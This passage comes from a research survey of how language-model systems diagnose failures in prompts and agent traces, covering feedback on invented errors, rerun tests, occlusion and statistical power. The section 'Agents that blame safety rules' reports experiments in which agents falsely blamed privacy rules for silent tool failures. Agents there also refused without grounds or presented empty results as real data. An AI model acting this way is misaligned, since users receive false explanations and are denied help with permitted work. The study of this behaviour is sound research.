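A fixed list makes the diagnoses easy to count, but some causes don't fit it well. The rounding rule in the pens example is clear and conflicts with no other instruction, so "ambiguous prompt" would be the nearest label, but it would be wrong.

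Chen and colleagues do not report how accurate the model's choices were. They had two experts label 200 failures with the same six causes, and the experts agreed fairly well (kappa = 0.77), but the paper doesn't compare the model's labels with theirs. The experts had only 90 minutes for all 200 traces, or 27 seconds each, which is little time to work out why an agent failed. Chen and colleagues say in their limitations that accuracy declines when a diagnosis requires reasoning about how the program would otherwise have run.

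The whole system's performance doesn't settle the question either. After two rounds, two Qwen3 models averaged 78.9% on three mathematics competitions, up from 58.5%, but each round also trained the model. The 58.5% was measured before any training, with a harness the system had already edited, and is 4.3 points above the score with a harness designed by people. But the system tested each edit, which would have removed many edits based on bad diagnoses.

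In one long run, the system added domain-specific instructions that lowered accuracy by about 16.5 points, then blamed the prompt and removed those instructions. By then it had scores from before and after the change, which are much better evidence than a trace.

Other systems allow more than one cause. *Prompt Codebooks* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) builds each prompt from a small selection of reusable instructions. Its diagnosing model is given the instructions that went into the prompt, and gives separate feedback on the selection, on how the instructions were combined, and on each instruction. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for customer-service agents, warns that a failure soon after a change to the instructions doesn't prove that the change caused it. The system labels the cause "unknown" when it cannot isolate it.

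Some prompt faults are easier to identify because the system stores its intermediate results. In *Beyond the Harness* (2026), one model selects and summarises background information, and another uses the summary to write database queries. If a necessary fact was in the selected information but not in the summary, the diagnosing model blames the summariser's prompt. This diagnosis is mostly a comparison of two texts, but it still involves a guess, since a better prompt might not have made the summariser keep the fact.

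### Feedback on invented errors

*Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) was the first to test directly whether such feedback depends on the actual failures. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2 70B attempted four tasks: counting objects, following directions, recognising sarcasm, and choosing the question that fits an answer. GPT-4 diagnosed their failures and rewrote the prompts.

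Ma and colleagues first compared a method that only rewords the prompt and keeps the best version with several methods that diagnose errors. With the same starting prompts and search procedure, rewording did about as well as diagnosing errors on many of the tasks.

They then gave GPT-4 errors that the solver, Llama 2, had not made, by flipping its answers to the practice questions and presenting the altered answers as failures. Everything else stayed the same. On three tasks, the resulting prompts did about as well as those based on real errors. On object counting, they did slightly worse, but the best scores were still close.

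This is strong evidence that the improvement did not depend much on a correct diagnosis. The feedback could still have helped in both cases, because the search kept the prompts that scored best on real questions. If GPT-4 made enough suggestions, the search could find the good ones regardless of which errors led to them.

Ma and colleagues also had GPT-4 group the feedback on the counting task by subject. The main groups were largely the same, with similar shares, for real and invented errors by Llama 2 and real errors by GPT-3.5-Turbo. One frequent comment, that the solver might not count "a" or "an" as one, made up 12% of the feedback on invented errors, 20% on Llama 2's real errors and 22.7% on GPT-3.5-Turbo's. GPT-4 sometimes raised this concern even when the prompt clearly addressed it.

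From the second round of rewriting on, more than half of the comments on a prompt fell into the same group as an earlier comment on that prompt. Ma and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was making educated guesses from its general knowledge of the task. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may instead have found a real problem that the rewritten prompt failed to fix, in which case it would be right to raise the problem again.

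Some of the feedback did add useful content. The researchers took prompts that GPT-4 had rewritten after one or two rounds of diagnosis, searched for better wordings with the same meaning, and compared the best of these with the best rewordings of the original prompts. The reworded GPT-4 prompts did better on most tasks, so GPT-4 must have added something that rewording alone did not. They also usually beat the best prompts from the full diagnostic method, which suggests that GPT-4's changes were often useful but worded in a way that didn't suit the solver.

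A sound diagnosis may not lead to an improvement, because the solver may ignore the instruction meant to fix the problem. In a further test, the researchers added simple instructions to the prompts, such as to include the word "Alright" in the response. Llama 2 followed them less than half the time in most rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo less than 30% of the time. Current models follow instructions far better, so this should matter less now.

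### Feedback based on wrong answers

Melcer and colleagues ran a similar test with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved the problems, diagnosed the failures and rewrote the prompts. They used logic puzzles called Web of Lies, arithmetic problems with invented operators, and the hardest part of GPQA. In some trials, they replaced the correct answers in the feedback with wrong ones; for GPQA, they marked the next option in the list as correct. In others, they left the answers out.

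In the basic version, each rewritten prompt replaced the previous one without being tested. The researchers ran this version 30 times per setting. In the validated version, the program tested three new prompts at a time and kept the best one if it beat the current prompt. Testing cost much more, so they ran this version only five times per setting.

Wrong answers did not significantly reduce accuracy on any dataset in either version. Leaving the answers out significantly reduced accuracy only on Web of Lies in the basic version.

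The basic trials are reasonably good evidence about large effects, because each comparison had a 79% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations, though they could have missed smaller effects. The validated trials had only a 12% chance of detecting a difference that large, so the lack of a significant loss there is very weak evidence that wrong answers did no serious damage.

Melcer and colleagues think that most of the improvement comes from general instructions to, for example, reason step by step, avoid answering "unknown", or keep answers short enough for the length limit. A model can write such advice without identifying why a particular answer was wrong. This would also help explain the result for Web of Lies, where Claude often answered "unknown", which is occasionally right but usually wrong. Feedback that included an answer, even a random one, would often show that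 the puzzle called for a "yes" or "no", while feedback without answers would not.

One of the best prompts for Web of Lies came from a false diagnosis. A second model, which evaluated the answers in that trial without seeing the correct ones, rejected a set of "unknown" answers. It concluded that all three characters were telling the truth, although the status of one could not be determined. The feedback then stated that these puzzles always have definite answers, and the new prompt instructed the solver never to accept "unknown" too early. Accuracy rose because "unknown" was usually wrong. When the feedback included the correct answers, the prompts typically gained a milder and more accurate instruction to try several approaches first, but the solver often gave up anyway.

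However, the model did learn something from the failed cases, even if it was mostly about the kind of answer the task required. When Claude improved a prompt without seeing any practice problems, accuracy rose on GPQA and the arithmetic task. Feedback on practice problems led to higher accuracy than this on the arithmetic task, and the basic version also did so on Web of Lies.

### Failures against successes

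Other experiments suggest that real failures matter a good deal. *STEVE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on problems the solver got wrong with feedback on problems it got right. The solver was GPT-3.5 Turbo, and stronger models wrote the feedback and the new prompts. The table gives accuracy on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K), general-knowledge questions that take several steps (StrategyQA) and object counting.

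| Source of feedback | GSM8K | StrategyQA | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting prompt) | 76.3% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Successes only | 76.5% | 86.8% | 76.1% |
| Successes and failures | 82.5% | 90.1% | 87.1% |
| Failures only, new prompts unchecked | 84.1% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| Failures only, new prompts checked | 86.2% | 93.2% | 95.7% |

The check in the last row guards against advice that suits only hard problems. In one example, unchecked feedback first raised accuracy to 88.9%, but after 12 rounds the prompt had grown to more than 1,000 tokens and accuracy had fallen to 73.2%. STEVE therefore scores each new prompt as

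improvement on the failures − λ × loss on problems the starting prompt solved

and keeps the current prompt unless a new one scores above zero. The weight λ starts at 1.5 and rises by 0.1 each round, so the check becomes stricter.

Feedback on successes was useless or slightly harmful. Using failures alone helps less than a comparison with the last row suggests, because the figures for mixed feedback are identical to those the paper gives for TextGrad, an existing method without this check. It is fairer to compare those figures with the results for unchecked prompts. In that comparison, leaving out the successes gained 1.6 points on GSM8K, 1.4 on StrategyQA and 5.1 on counting objects.

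*What Should the Reflector See?* (Zhou and Cheng, 2026) made a broader comparison on five datasets covering mathematics, science, instruction following and reading, with Qwen3.5-9B as both solver and diagnosing model. The table shows the gain over the starting prompt in percentage points. One mathematics dataset, LiveBench-Math, has its own column because its gains were so large.

| What the model saw when rewriting | All five datasets | LiveBench-Math | Average of the other four |
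|---|---|---|---|
| Failures only | +8.0 | +33.7 | +1.5 |
| Balanced mix of failures and successes | +7.5 | +28.2 | +2.3 |
| Random mix of failures and successes | +3.6 | +13.3 | +1.3 |
| No cases, new prompts tested on a few problems | +4.5 | +12.2 | +2.5 |
| No cases, new prompts not tested this way | +1.4 | +6.8 | 0.0 |

Showing the model only failures gave the largest average gain, but almost all of that lead came from LiveBench-Math. On the other four datasets, a model that saw no cases did slightly better, provided the program tested its suggestions. Each method ran only one search per dataset, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The results do not support a general rule that including successes makes the feedback worse.

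The findings on failures and successes seem to contradict those on invented errors and wrong answers because the experiments varied different things. Ma and colleagues compared real errors with invented ones, and Melcer and colleagues compared right labels with wrong ones. In both cases, the diagnosing model saw answers marked as mistakes, so it had a reason to suggest changes. In the successes-only condition of *STEVE*, the model had to improve a prompt that had just worked, so it had no problem to fix.

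A model could produce all these results by responding to apparent errors with sensible general advice, whether or not the errors are real. Some of Ma and colleagues' invented errors must have been answers that Llama 2 had originally got right, yet they still led to good prompts. Xu and colleagues did not test invented errors or wrong labels, so their results don't show that the feedback identified the real causes. Counting objects may be a partial exception, because it is the only task on which real errors helped slightly more than invented ones in Ma and colleagues' experiment, and it also benefited most from failures in *STEVE*.

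Two other results suggest that the content of the failures does matter. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) normally shows the model three failed cases, each with the request, the requirements that the reply missed and the beginning of the reply. Accuracy was 8.8 points lower when the model received only a count of failures by type. This is compatible with Melcer and colleagues' explanation, since the cases, unlike a count, show what kind of reply the task requires.

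*ESPO* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can find a bad instruction. It starts from deliberately weak prompts, one of which tells the solver to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. Across seven datasets, these prompts averaged 31.1%. Adding worked examples without changing the instruction gave 29.7%. GEPA and ESPO, two methods in which a model reads failures, reached 70.9% and 74.7%. The models evidently replaced or overrode the bad instructions. But these instructions were obviously poor, and a model might have rewritten them without seeing any failures.

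### Agents that blame safety rules

An agent may also blame a failure on an unrelated rule when it explains the failure to the user. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested this with tools that failed silently, reporting success but returning an empty list, a blank field, an unexplained error code or a record with almost everything missing.

The test had 30 routine requests and 12 simulated business tools for tasks such as looking up account balances and medical records. Each of four models handled every request with each type of failure, for a total of 480 runs. The prompt and tool descriptions contained no privacy or security rules. A separate model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, classified the agents' replies. Of the 396 replies left after excluding 84 runs that ended in errors, 43.2% admitted a technical problem, 56.6% treated the empty result as real information, and one (0.25%) was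 an unfounded refusal.

Singh then repeated the experiment, telling the agent in the prompt to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted, confidential or unauthorised information. The table shows the number of unfounded refusals.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Prompt with safety language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 of 117 | 4 of 120 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1 of 96 | 3 of 75 |
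| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 63 | 2 of 65 |
| All | 1 of 396 (0.25%) | 15 of 380 (3.95%) |

When a user asked for a patient's allergies, one agent blamed "privacy and security protocols", although the tool had returned no usable data. Nine of the 15 refusals involved the medical records tool, which only two of the 30 requests used.

The increase is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. Singh's figure of a 15.6-fold rise depends on a single case in the first experiment, in which the model claimed that the task exceeded the available functions and didn't mention privacy or policy. The runs also reused the same 30 requests, so they were not fully independent. The classification seems sound, since a human reviewer who could not see the model's labels agreed with them on 15 of the 16 refusals.

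Some refusals may have been justified once the prompt included the safety language, since an agent could reasonably regard a medical record as confidential. But the agent had already called the tool, and it had nothing to report because the tool had failed. The count of replies that treated an empty result as real may also overstate the errors, since an empty list with a success code can mean that there are no records.

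The safety language therefore caused the false explanation but not the missing data. A diagnosing model that read only the reply might recommend loosening the privacy rule, but the tool would still return nothing. A careful reader could find the empty result in the full trace.

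## Testing a suspected cause by changing it and rerunning

A diagnosis that comes from reading a trace is a hypothesis. A rerun test checks it by changing the suspected cause, keeping everything else the same, and running the solver again. If step 2 caused the failure in the pens trace, the solver should usually succeed once step 2 is changed to keep the total at £4.20. If the rounding rule caused it, the solver should usually succeed once the rule is removed.

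One successful rerun proves little, because a solver that fails on a problem 80% of the time will succeed in one rerun out of five with no change at all. The test therefore needs a control, in which the solver runs again from the same point without the change:

effect of the change = success rate with the change − success rate without it

If the solver succeeds in 4 of 20 reruns with the original step and 14 of 20 with a corrected step, the correction raises the success rate by an estimated 50 percentage points, from 20% to 70%.

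### Replacing one step at a time

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test every step of a failed trace except the last. A model reads the problem, the earlier steps, the step in question and a description of the failure, and proposes three slightly edited replacements. The program inserts each replacement, works out the rest of the trace again and checks the result. The step's causal responsibility score (CRS) is

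CRS = 1 if at least one of the three replacements turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise.

If several replacements succeed, the program keeps the one that changes the fewest words.

The researchers tried this on school mathematics (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP), hard web questions (SealQA Hard) and medical web questions (MedBrowseComp).

| Problem set | Solver | Failures repaired | How the program judged the new outcome |
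|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | A model predicted it |
| MBPP | GPT-5 Chat | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | It ran the code |
| SealQA Hard | Gemini 3 Flash | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | A model judged it |
| MedBrowseComp | Gemini 3 Flash | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | A model judged it |

Altogether, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%. But only the 201 repaired programs passed an actual execution test. For the other 354 repairs, the verdict came from a language model, which is the kind of judgement a rerun test is supposed to replace. When the researchers checked samples of the web repairs by hand, 20 of 22 clear cases on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp were right. (The counts for MBPP also contain an error, since 523 successes and 488 failures don't add up to the stated 947 problems.)

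The model that proposed the replacements could also see the correct answer, though it was told not to use it directly. A replacement that included the answer could turn failure into success at almost any step, even one that was not at fault. When the model could not see the answer, the share of proposals that worked fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on SealQA Hard and from 64.7% to 58.7% on MedBrowseComp. It hardly changed on GSM8K and rose on MBPP.

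The score also has no control, so a harmless step can score 1 by luck. If reruns from that step succeed 20% of the time anyway, at least one of three will succeed 1 − 0.8³ = 49% of the time. The paper reports that 68–84% of the steps with a score of 1 had a replacement that reversed the outcome. By its own definitions this should be 100%, since a step scores 1 only if a replacement reverses the outcome. The lower figures would make sense if some replacements worked once and then failed, but the paper doesn't explain them.

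Even without luck, a score of 1 means only that the trace can be repaired at that step, and the error may have begun at another. In the pens trace, step 2 would score 1, but so would step 3 if the model changed "10 − 4" to "10 − 4.20". A model can also repair a trace without finding the error. Self-Refine, a method in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole solution, repaired 80.3% of the MBPP failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow, though with larger edits.

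Bonagiri and colleagues report a cost of 5 to 15 cents per successful repair. Their total spending, which includes the original runs, works out to about 5 cents per repair on MBPP and 51 cents on SealQA Hard.

### Comparing a failed attempt with a successful one

Zhu, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *HPFA*, a different group from the one behind RAFFLES, define the root cause as the earliest step that a replacement can repair:

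k = the smallest j for which some replacement of step j leads to success

This rule picks step 2 of the pens trace over step 3. It can also pick a step that is too early. If a replacement for step 1 gave the cost as "£4.20, keeping the pence from here on", the solver might well reach £5.80, and step 1 would count as the root cause even though it contains no error.

Testing every step of a long trace takes a lot of computation, so the method uses a successful attempt to narrow the search. The solver tries the same problem up to eight times, until it has both succeeded and failed. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, the program drops the problem. Otherwise, a model splits the successful and failed attempts into small steps, matches the steps that do the same thing, and records which earlier steps each step depends on. The result is a hypergraph, a network in which one link can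 join several premises to a conclusion.

The program starts from the successful answer and follows these links backwards until it reaches a step that both attempts share. The suspects are the steps after this point in the failed attempt that have no match in the successful one. The program replaces each suspect in turn and reruns the solver. If no replacement works, it moves further back and tries again.

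In the pens example, a successful attempt would go straight from £4.20 to £5.80. The last step before £5.80 that it shares with the failed trace is £4.20, so steps 2 and 3 of the failed trace are the suspected causes.

Zhu and colleagues compared this method with two earlier ones, AgentDebug and AgenTracer, and with a version of it that used pairs of attempts but no hypergraph. Qwen3-8B attempted the mathematics and coding problems, and GPT-4o answered questions about CoQA passages from which a program had removed personal details. The table gives the share of failures that became successes when the step a method identified was replaced, after five rounds of searching.

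| Problem set | Full method | Paired attempts, no hypergraph | AgentDebug | AgenTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 64.6% | 54.9% | 30.9% | 27.3% |
| GSM8K | 76.9% | 81.4% | 37.6% | 46.2% |
| CoQA | 53.7% | 42.6% | 20.4% | 22.2% |
| KodCode | 53.4% | 34.8% | 16.8% | 11.5% |
| MBPP | 23.0% | 11.9% | 5.8% | 5.0% |

Having a successful attempt for comparison helped a lot on every set. Adding the hypergraph raised scores by another 10 to 19 points on four of the sets but lowered the score by 4.5 points on GSM8K. GSM8K traces were the shortest of the mathematics and coding traces, averaging about 8 steps, and the gain was largest on KodCode, where traces averaged 18. With as few steps as GSM8K traces have, comparing two attempts may be enough, and a badly drawn hypergraph can only make the faulty step harder to find. Two people reviewed 50 of the hypergraphs, and both found 44 of them reasonable.

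These percentages probably overstate how often the named step was the cause. The study used only problems that the solver had already solved at least once in eight tries, so some reruns would have succeeded whatever the program changed. Zhu and colleagues do not report how often the solver succeeded from the same point without a repair. They show that their method repaired more failures than the two earlier ones in a similar running time, but it needs up to eight attempts at each problem before the search begins.

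### Correcting the first error, with controls

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) reduced the role of luck by using 334 competition problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. For each problem, the model compared its own failed trace with a reference solution, identified the first wrong step and wrote a single replacement for it. The model then kept the steps before the error, added the replacement, and generated many continuations from that point.

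The controls are the most useful part of this experiment. The table shows how many problems the solver got right at least once, depending on what it continued from.

| Starting point | Problems solved, out of 334 |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The steps before the error | 31 |
| Those steps and the original wrong step | 29 |
| Those steps and a replacement written without the reference | 47 |
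| Those steps and a replacement written with the reference | 80 |
| Those steps and a larger model's replacement, written with the reference | 101 |

Cutting off the wrong step and letting the solver try again made almost no difference (31 problems against 29). Tyen and colleagues found that this helped on much simpler tasks, but here the solver evidently needed to know what to do instead. Replacing the wrong step with one written using the reference solution raised the share of successful runs from 0.0713% to 1.56%, a 22-fold increase, but almost every run still failed.

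(The lower of those rates doesn't fit the 32 runs per problem that the paper states. Solving 29 problems takes at least 29 successes, which would be 0.27% of 10,688 runs. About 128 runs per problem would fit. If only the controls had that many, the replacements helped even more than the problem counts suggest.)

It is less certain that the replacements worked because they corrected the right step. A replacement based on the reference solution can also hint at how to solve the rest of the problem, even though the researchers discarded any that contained the final answer. The result was weaker without the reference solution (47 problems), which suggests that the information in it mattered a great deal.

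Yang and colleagues compared the replacements with ordinary hints taken from the opening of the reference solution. The solver solved 18 of 176 problems with the replacements and 11 with the hints. But the researchers had picked these problems because the solver had failed each one 16 times with such hints, so the comparison was biased towards the replacements. A better control would insert an equally informative correction at a different step.

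Each diagnosis takes little compute because the model names the step and writes the replacement in one call, but checking the replacements takes much more. To collect training examples, the researchers kept only replacements that led to success in at least one of 32 continuations. Checking 4,048 problems took about 130,000 continuations and produced successful replacements for 1,076 of them. Training on these examples, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the model's accuracy on a set of Olympiad-level problems by about 14 points.

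### Seeing whether the error recurs on new tasks

Repairing one trace doesn't show whether the solver tends to repeat the mistake. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this by building new tasks. When an agent fails, a model explains what the agent did wrong, under what condition, and what it should have done. Another model call then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format.

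For example, an agent analyses a table and computes the right total, but stops without saving the report. A sibling task might ask for a database query and a file in a different format, but would still require the agent to save its result. The same agent attempts each sibling up to three times, and a model judges whether the error recurred. The error counts as the agent's own behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of the siblings, with a minimum of three siblings.

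The researchers tested 119 explanations this way:

| Result | Explanations |
|---|---|
| Recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
| Recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Of the 94 explanations with enough tests, about half described an error that never recurred, and only 21% described one that recurred reliably. A developer who changed the prompt after every plausible explanation would often be responding to a one-off failure. But an error might also fail to recur because the model misidentified the condition that caused it, or because the siblings did not reproduce that condition properly.

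If the error recurs, that doesn't prove the condition causes it either. In a sibling of the pens problem, the solver might have to find the change from £10 for two notebooks at £2.30 each, with the same rounding rule. If the solver rounds again, it may be following the rule, or it may round prices whatever the prompt says. Only a sibling without the rule could show which is happening, and Huang and colleagues do not describe tests that leave the condition out.

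Building sound tasks takes a lot of work. Of 1,451 attempts to build a task, automatic checks rejected 349 and a reviewing model rejected another 638, most often because an agent could earn credit through a shortcut. Running the agents also took a lot of compute. In a separate replay of fixed tasks, the average run used between 112,000 and 3.49 million input tokens, depending on the agent.

### Removing part of the prompt

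A prompt component affects every problem the solver attempts, so the rerun test has to cover many problems. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Prompt itself*, present a method called HAPO that divides a prompt into segments and removes them one at a time, which they call occlusion. In round t, segment k gets the score

s_k(t) = λ · s_k(t − 1) + (1 − λ) · average of [L(prompt without k) − L(full prompt)]

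L is the loss, which can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The average covers only the cases the solver got wrong with the full prompt. The constant λ sets how much of the previous round's score carries over, and another formula mixes in the gains from earlier edits to the same segment.

Because the solver failed all these cases with the full prompt, L(full prompt) is always 1. The difference in brackets is 0 if the solver still fails without the segment and −1 if it succeeds. In the earlier example, removing a rule fixed 50 of 70 failures, so with λ = 0 the rule scores −50/70, or about −0.71. A segment with no effect scores 0.

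With this loss, a harmful segment therefore gets a negative score. Yet the paper selects the four segments with the highest scores, which, taken literally, would tend to miss the harmful ones. The program presumably reverses the sign or ranks the scores by absolute value.

The formula also needs a control for luck. HAPO runs the solver at temperature 1, so some failed cases would succeed in a second run with the full prompt. If 10 of the 70 failures did so, the rule would account for only 40 of the 50 apparent cures. The score also covers only failures, so it misses any right answers the solver would lose without the segment. HAPO checks for this later by testing each edited prompt on a separate set of problems. The whole procedure averages about 2,080 model calls per task.

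### Letting a model choose which component to edit

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Structure Factorization*, start with the model's diagnosis and then test an edit. Their method, aPSF, works as follows:

1. A model divides the prompt into components suited to the task, such as understanding the problem, carrying out the calculation and checking the result.
2. The program edits each component once, in order.
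3. From then on, the model reads failed cases, explains each error and chooses the one component that it considers most to blame.
4. It writes four new versions of that component, and the program tests each one on 50 validation problems with the rest of the prompt unchanged.
5. The program keeps the best version if it gets at least one more problem right than the current prompt.

The process runs for at most ten rounds. On a task that required ordering five objects, the model traced 80% of the failures to mistakes in building the order. The program edited the component that builds the order in eight of the ten rounds, and validation accuracy rose from 70% to 76%.

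As the experiment with invented errors showed, an improvement like this doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because validation rejects bad edits regardless of their source. To isolate the model's contribution, Liu and colleagues changed only how the program chose the component.

| How the program chose the component | GSM8K | AQUA |
|---|---|---|
| The model's diagnosis | 90.0% | 82.5% |
| At random | 89.8% | 79.5% |
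| Each in turn | 90.0% | 79.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 90.6% | 78.0% |

Thompson sampling favours options that have worked well so far but keeps trying the others. The model's diagnosis made no real difference on GSM8K. On AQUA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, it raised accuracy by 3 points over a random choice. This gain is encouraging but not conclusive, because the method's accuracy on AQUA had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across runs, and the paper doesn't report one for the alternatives.

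The model's choice can also have only a limited effect, because the first pass covers every component. On MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, the method reached its best validation score in the first round, before the model had chosen anything.

Changing one component at a time seemed to help. When Liu and colleagues allowed an edit to alter several components at once, average accuracy over four datasets fell from 79.1% to 78.1%.

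Chen and colleagues report a larger advantage for HAPO's choices over a random strategy, 76.8% against 70.2% on one task and 65.7% against 58.3% on another. But the better version used its full set of instructions for rewriting prompts, so the gain may not come from the choices alone. HAPO also works from only 3% of each task's problems, which is seven or eight problems for a task with 250.

*AgentGrad* (Chu, Seo and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar question for teams of agents, each with its own prompt. It gives a hint to one agent at a time, starting with the last, and reruns the team, instead of asking a model which prompt is to blame. It then edits the prompt of the first agent whose hint leads to success.

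Adding this test to a basic method raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy from 67.9% to 69.3% on questions that require several facts, and from 85.7% to 89.6% on a privacy task. Each gain is only about one and a half times its standard error over three runs, so both could be due to chance.

The hints can contain the correct answer or the requirements that the output must meet. The last agent, which is tried first, may therefore fix a failure just by using its hint, even if another agent caused it. Chu and colleagues acknowledge that they look for an agent whose correction is enough to fix the failure, not for the one responsible. That is a sensible aim for improving prompts, but it doesn't necessarily show what went wrong.

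### When two components each suffice

Removing components one at a time can miss a cause completely. Suppose the worked example in the pens prompt also rounds its intermediate results. The solver will then round if the prompt contains the rule, the example or both. Removing only one changes nothing because the other remains, so each component scores zero, even though removing both would fix the failure.

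Conversely, the solver might round only if the prompt contains both the rule and an example that applies it. The table gives the share of runs that fail in each situation.

| Components in the prompt | Either one is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rule only | 1 | 0 |
| Worked example only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the blame among a prompt's components. A component's value is the average change in the failure rate when it is added, taken over every order in which the components could be added. If a prompt has two components, a rule and an example, and either one alone makes the solver fail every time, then adding the rule first raises the failure rate from 0 to 1, while adding it second changes nothing because the solver already fails. The rule's value is therefore ½, and so is the example's.

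For n components, the Shapley value of component i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

S runs over every group of the other components, |S| is the number of components in S, and v(S) is the failure rate when the prompt contains only that group. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in S come before i. The components' values add up to the difference between the failure rate with all the components and the rate with none.

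However, Shapley values don't show which components to delete. They give each component ½ in both columns of the table, although deleting just one component has no effect in the first column and deleting either one fixes the failure in the second. One-at-a-time removal does distinguish the two cases, since each removal scores 0 in the first and fully fixes the failure in the second. For repairing the prompt, the four failure rates are more useful than either summary.

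Measuring every combination quickly becomes impractical as the number of components grows. Four components need 16 prompts, but ten need 1,024, and testing each of those on 50 problems would take 51,200 runs. Programs can instead estimate Shapley values from a random sample of orders. Removing components singly and in pairs is a way to check for overlapping causes with fewer runs, and it takes ten modified prompts when there are four components.

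None of the prompt methods above does this routinely. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that aPSF assumes its components are partly independent and may underestimate their interactions. In the *AgentGrad* experiments, hints to one agent at a time fixed 186 of 244 failures, and hints to all the agents at once fixed 190. An agent that has the answer can often overcome several faults by itself, so these figures are weak evidence of how often two parts of a prompt each cause the same failure.

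### How many problems a test needs

Small validation sets make it hard to tell whether a change helped at all. With 50 problems, one extra correct answer raises accuracy by 2 points, which is enough for aPSF to accept an edit. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n problems is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

At 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 5.7 points, nearly three times the gain. If each prompt were tested on a different set of 50 problems, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be about 8 points.

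A paired comparison improves on this by giving both prompts the same problems. Problems that both prompts get right or both get wrong cancel out, and only the answers that change matter. If a new prompt fixes c wrong answers and breaks b right ones, the gain is (c − b)/n and its standard error is approximately

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

Suppose the new prompt fixes three answers and breaks two. The gain is again 2 points, but the standard error is now about 4.5 points instead of 8, which is still far too large to show that the new prompt is better. Even an edit that breaks nothing has to fix at least six of the 50 answers to be statistically significant in a standard two-sided test at the 5% level. Five fixes are not enough, because five flips of a fair coin all land the same way about 6% of the time.

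Detecting a 2-point gain with a standard error of 1 point takes about 1,000 problems if both prompts are run on the same problems and one answer in ten changes. If each prompt is run on a separate set, it takes about 3,200 problems per prompt.

Zhu and colleagues give a real example with 500 mathematics problems. Qwen3-8B first answered directly, then tried again after a diagnosis of its reasoning. When it diagnosed itself, the second attempt fixed 39 answers and broke 27, a gain of 2.4 points. With a diagnosing model trained on their rerun results, it fixed 69 and broke 42, a gain of 5.4 points. They used McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of change:

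χ² = (c − b)² / (b + c)

For the trained model, this gives 27²/111 ≈ 6.6 (p = 0.010). For self-diagnosis, it gives 12²/66 ≈ 2.2 (p = 0.14), so its gain of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance, even with 500 problems.

Testing several edits and keeping the best makes the problem worse, because the highest score is partly due to luck. If four edits were all just as good as the current prompt, and each measured gain had an independent standard error of 4.5 points, the best of the four would appear to gain about 4.6 points on average. This may explain a result from Liu and colleagues on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers. When they doubled the number of candidates per round from four to eight, accuracy on new problems fell from 54.8% to 50.8%. They suspect that some candidates suited the 50 validation problems but not others. Retesting the chosen edit on problems not used to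 choose it would give a fairer estimate of its gain.

### Tracing the error inside the model

With access to a model's weights, a researcher can look for the influence of a prompt component without removing it. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, start at the first token where an answer goes wrong. Before writing each token, a model gives every possible token a score called a logit. The researchers take the difference between the logit of the wrong token and that of a correct alternative:

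Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(correct token)

They then work backwards through the model's layers, dividing this difference among the input tokens. In the pens trace, this could show whether the rule or the worked example did more to make the model write £4 instead of £4.20 in step 2.

The researchers applied the method to failures by models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, on tasks involving instructions, mathematics, code and agents. For each failure, they looked for a wrong token and a correct one that put the answer back on track when substituted for it, which is itself a small rerun test. They found pairs that met this and their other requirements for only 17–41% of the failures, depending on the task. The attributions were informative in some but not all of those cases. The attributions also describe how the model arrived at the wrong token with the full prompt in place, so a developer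 would still have to remove the rule to learn whether the solver does better without it.

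## Combining model diagnosis with pattern matching and formal checks

A program can check some facts about a trace exactly, such as whether three times £1.40 is £4.20 or whether a tool call includes every required field, and it gives the same answer every time. But it can check only what someone has stated precisely, and much of what agents produce is hard to state that way. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that an agent may answer the same request in several acceptable ways, so a test that expects one particular answer can reject good ones. A language model can judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, though less reliably. Hybrid methods use a program for the exact checks and a model for questions of meaning.

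A language model and a checking program can be combined in three ways. The program can run first, so that the model reads its findings along with the reasoning trace. The model can go first, for instance by translating the reasoning into formal logic, and the program then checks the result. Or the two can diagnose the trace separately, with a fixed rule for handling disagreements.

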